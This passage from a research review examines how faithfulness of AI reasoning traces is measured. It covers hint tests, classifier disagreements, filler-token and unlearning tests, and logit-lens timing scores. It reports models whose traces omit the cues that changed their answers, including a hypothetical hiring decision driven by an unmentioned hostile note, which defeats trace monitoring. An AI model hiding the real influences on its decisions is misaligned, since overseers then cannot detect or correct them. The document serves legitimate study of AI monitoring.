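To test gap-filling directly, each judge could try to write the deleted step from the remaining text. If a judge overrates mainly the solutions whose gaps it can fill, its own ability is the likely cause. Problems built on invented rules would also help, since no judge could know the rules beforehand. If ability is the cause, more skill would help judges in some tests and hurt them in others. The chess judges were too weak to recover moves from masked explanations, but a stronger judge may recover so much that it cannot tell what a trace omits.

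### Three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces

Judges also decide the outcome of the *hint test*, the source of many claims that reasoning traces are unfaithful. The experimenter adds a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion, and keeps the cases where the model switches to that answer. A trace is scored as faithful if it acknowledges the cue, and a person or an automated judge has to decide what counts as acknowledgement.

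Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from 12 openly available models. In every trace, the model had switched to a wrong answer that the cue suggested.

- A keyword search looks for any of 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested".
- A two-stage pipeline runs the same search first and passes the traces without a match to a panel of three language models, which decide by majority vote.
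- Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, decides whether the cue served as a reason for the answer.

The table gives the share of traces that each classifier called faithful, with the model's rank in brackets.

| Traces | Keyword search | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
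| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

The pipeline and Sonnet rankings correlated at 0.67, so they were broadly similar for the best and worst models but not for those in between. Anyone using only the pipeline would have concluded that Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models.

The two classifiers disagreed partly because they answer different questions and partly because one of them made mistakes. Suppose a trace reads, "The professor suggested B. After careful analysis, I also arrive at B." The keyword search finds a mention and calls the trace faithful, but Sonnet treats the mention as incidental and calls the trace unfaithful. With the professor's opinion as the cue, 883 traces were faithful according to the pipeline alone and 2 according to Sonnet alone, a split too one-sided to come from random mistakes.

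Across all the cues, the pipeline alone called 2,046 traces faithful, and Sonnet alone called 722 faithful. The keyword search had found nothing in the 722, so they went to the panel. *Lie to Me*, a companion study (Young, 2026), reports that the panel and Sonnet had the same instructions, so a different definition cannot explain why they disagreed on these traces. Some of the disagreements may have arisen simply because the panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace.

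Similar overall rates can also hide disagreements on individual traces. For a cue about what an automatic grader expected, the pipeline and Sonnet gave different verdicts on 543 of 2,829 traces, but their rates differed by only 2.9 points because most of these disagreements cancelled out.

Young does not say which judge is right, and there were no human labels to check them against. Sonnet's stricter criterion seems better for finding hidden influences. The model gave a different answer without the cue, so a trace that presents the answer as the result of careful analysis probably leaves out what changed it. Some exceptions are likely, because Young compared one run with the cue and one without, and an answer can change by chance.

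Comparing studies is harder still. As Young notes, Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such cues 39% of the time, about half of Sonnet's 74.8%. Young's cues were more explicit, the classifier was different, and the model version may have been too. Results also depend on which text is searched. Keyword searches in *Lie to Me* found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users.

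### Traces that fail the hint test and pass another

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test measures something narrower than faithfulness. They applied two other tests to traces that had failed the hint test.

The *filler-token test* replaces the whole trace with three dots, leaves the hint in the prompt, and has the model answer again. The trace passes if the answer changes. The *unlearning test* adjusts the model's parameters to make one step of the trace less likely, then has the model answer without any trace. It repeats this for each step, and the trace passes if the answer changes at least once. The table adds up the counts over all datasets and three kinds of hint.

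| Model | Passed the filler-token test | Passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 151 of 587 (26%) | Not run |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32 of 890 (4%) | Not run |

Overall, 24% of the traces passed the filler-token test and 33% passed the unlearning test. The two tests cover different sets of traces, because the unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace, which is nearly the condition for failing the filler-token test. For Gemma-3-4B on one dataset with a professor's hint, 650 traces failed the filler-token test and 711 qualified for the unlearning test. Longer traces are also more likely to pass the unlearning test, because any one step is enough to pass.

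The hint in the prompt affects the filler-token results the same way the tutor's answer key does. When the hint was a line of metadata stating the answer, Llama-3.3-70B kept its answer without the trace in 658 of 659 cases. When the hint was a pattern of black squares, 14 of 38 traces passed. As in early answering, an unchanged answer does not show that the model ignored its trace.

Their mediation analysis splits a hint's effect into direct and indirect parts. The results are averages over many questions, so the analysis doesn't give a pass rate for individual traces.

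These findings are compatible with the hint test because it measures whether a trace discloses a known influence, while the other tests measure whether the trace, or knowledge expressed in it, affects the answer. As the indirect effects showed, a trace can change the answer without mentioning the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava describe such traces as incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any explanation in words has to leave something out. As evidence, they sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. If c of the n traces that follow the hint mention it,

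faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With a professor's hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With the other two hints it hardly rose for any of the three.

They argue that the steady rise points to incomplete reporting rather than occasional, random disclosure. But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of traces under either explanation. If each trace had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention 81% of the time. The contrast between kinds of hint is more informative, because it suggests that models readily mention a person's opinion but rarely mention a hidden pattern.

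The opposing view is that leaving out a decisive cue is itself a failure. In *Lie to Me*, Young warns that monitoring gives a false sense of security if unacknowledged factors can influence a model. For example, a model might reject a job applicant because of a manager's hostile note, while its trace omits the note and lists real weaknesses in the application. Those weaknesses may affect the decision, so the trace could pass the filler-token test, but a reviewer would miss the most important fact. The hint test looks only at cases where the cue appears to have changed the answer, so the omission can't be dismissed as minor. Young's objection is stronger for someone who relies on traces to find hidden influences. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is useful for measuring disclosure.

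### A removal score that runs backwards

Some disagreements do mean that a test is failing at its own task. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared several scores with human labels from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful. One score removes each of a trace's T steps in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability:

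score = (1/T) Σ |p(answer | full trace) − p(answer | trace without step i)|.

A high score should indicate a faithful trace. The researchers measured how often the score ranked a random faithful trace above a random unfaithful one. Guessing would give 0.5, but the result was 0.349, so the score usually ranked the two in the wrong order. Among traces with correct answers, faithful ones scored 0.230 on average and unfaithful ones 0.405.

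Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when one step is missing, while an answer based on a rationalisation depends more on the exact text. If so, the remaining text leaks the missing step, which is easiest to recover from the best traces.

Human labels are an imperfect standard for faithfulness, but flaws in them probably don't fully explain the reversed scores. The score also ran opposite to the labels on traces that were labeled by adding a hint and observing whether the answer changed. Statistical significance does not rule out this kind of error. All the measures that Jia and colleagues tested found a significant difference between their two models, including the one that ranked them in the wrong order.

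GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, scored 0.782, much better than the removal score. But people had marked 45% of the traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers, so scoring traces only by whether the answer was wrong gave 0.703. The judge did not see the correct answers, but it could often recognise a wrong one. When the researchers compared traces only within each group, the judge scored 0.830 for correct answers and 0.679 for wrong ones. It therefore detected more than wrong answers, but it was less reliable on traces with wrong answers, where unfaithfulness was more common.

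### Two timing scores that barely correlate

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two scores that seem closely related. Both use the *logit lens*, which converts a model's intermediate activations directly into word probabilities. The model counts as committed once the correct answer's probability exceeds 0.3.

The *early-commitment rate* is the share of traces in which the model is committed to an answer by the halfway point. The *timing-alignment score* is the share of steps at which the model's internal state matches its text: either the model is committed and the text has stated the answer, or neither is true. Timing alignment averaged 61.9%. Its correlation with the early-commitment rate was 0.048 over 56 combinations of model and benchmark.

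Li and colleagues expected this, because the scores measure different things. Suppose a model commits to an answer at step 2 of a ten-step trace. If the text also gives the answer at step 2, alignment is 100%. If the text gives it only at step 10, alignment is 20%, even though the model committed just as early. A model that commits late, at step 8, and states its answer there also has an alignment of 100%.

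The near-zero correlation is therefore no evidence that either score is faulty. With only 56 data points, a true correlation of about 0.3 in either direction would also be hard to rule out. The correlation compares benchmark averages, so the two scores could still be related among individual traces.

Measurement error is a separate problem. Both scores track the correct answer, so a model that settles on a wrong one can look perfectly aligned because it neither commits to the correct answer nor states it. The text check searches for the answer string, which may appear before the trace reaches a conclusion. Patchscopes, a different way of reading activations, agreed with the logit lens on only about 75% of steps. On nearly all the other steps, Patchscopes detected a commitment that the logit lens had missed.

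Li and colleagues also had three language-model judges classify mismatches from the text alone. The judges mostly agreed with one another, but they assigned 82% of the cases to a category that made up 1.4% of the detections based on the model's internal state. The categories overlap heavily, which explains part of the gap. Like the judge in *Reasoning Theater*, these judges could not see the internal state, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

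The internal readings and a corruption test agreed on which steps matter least. In 1,733 traces, the researchers took a step written after the model had apparently committed to an answer and replaced it with unrelated text from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step. On one set of logic problems, however, replacing the post-commitment step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the model still needed text there that the internal reading had marked as redundant.
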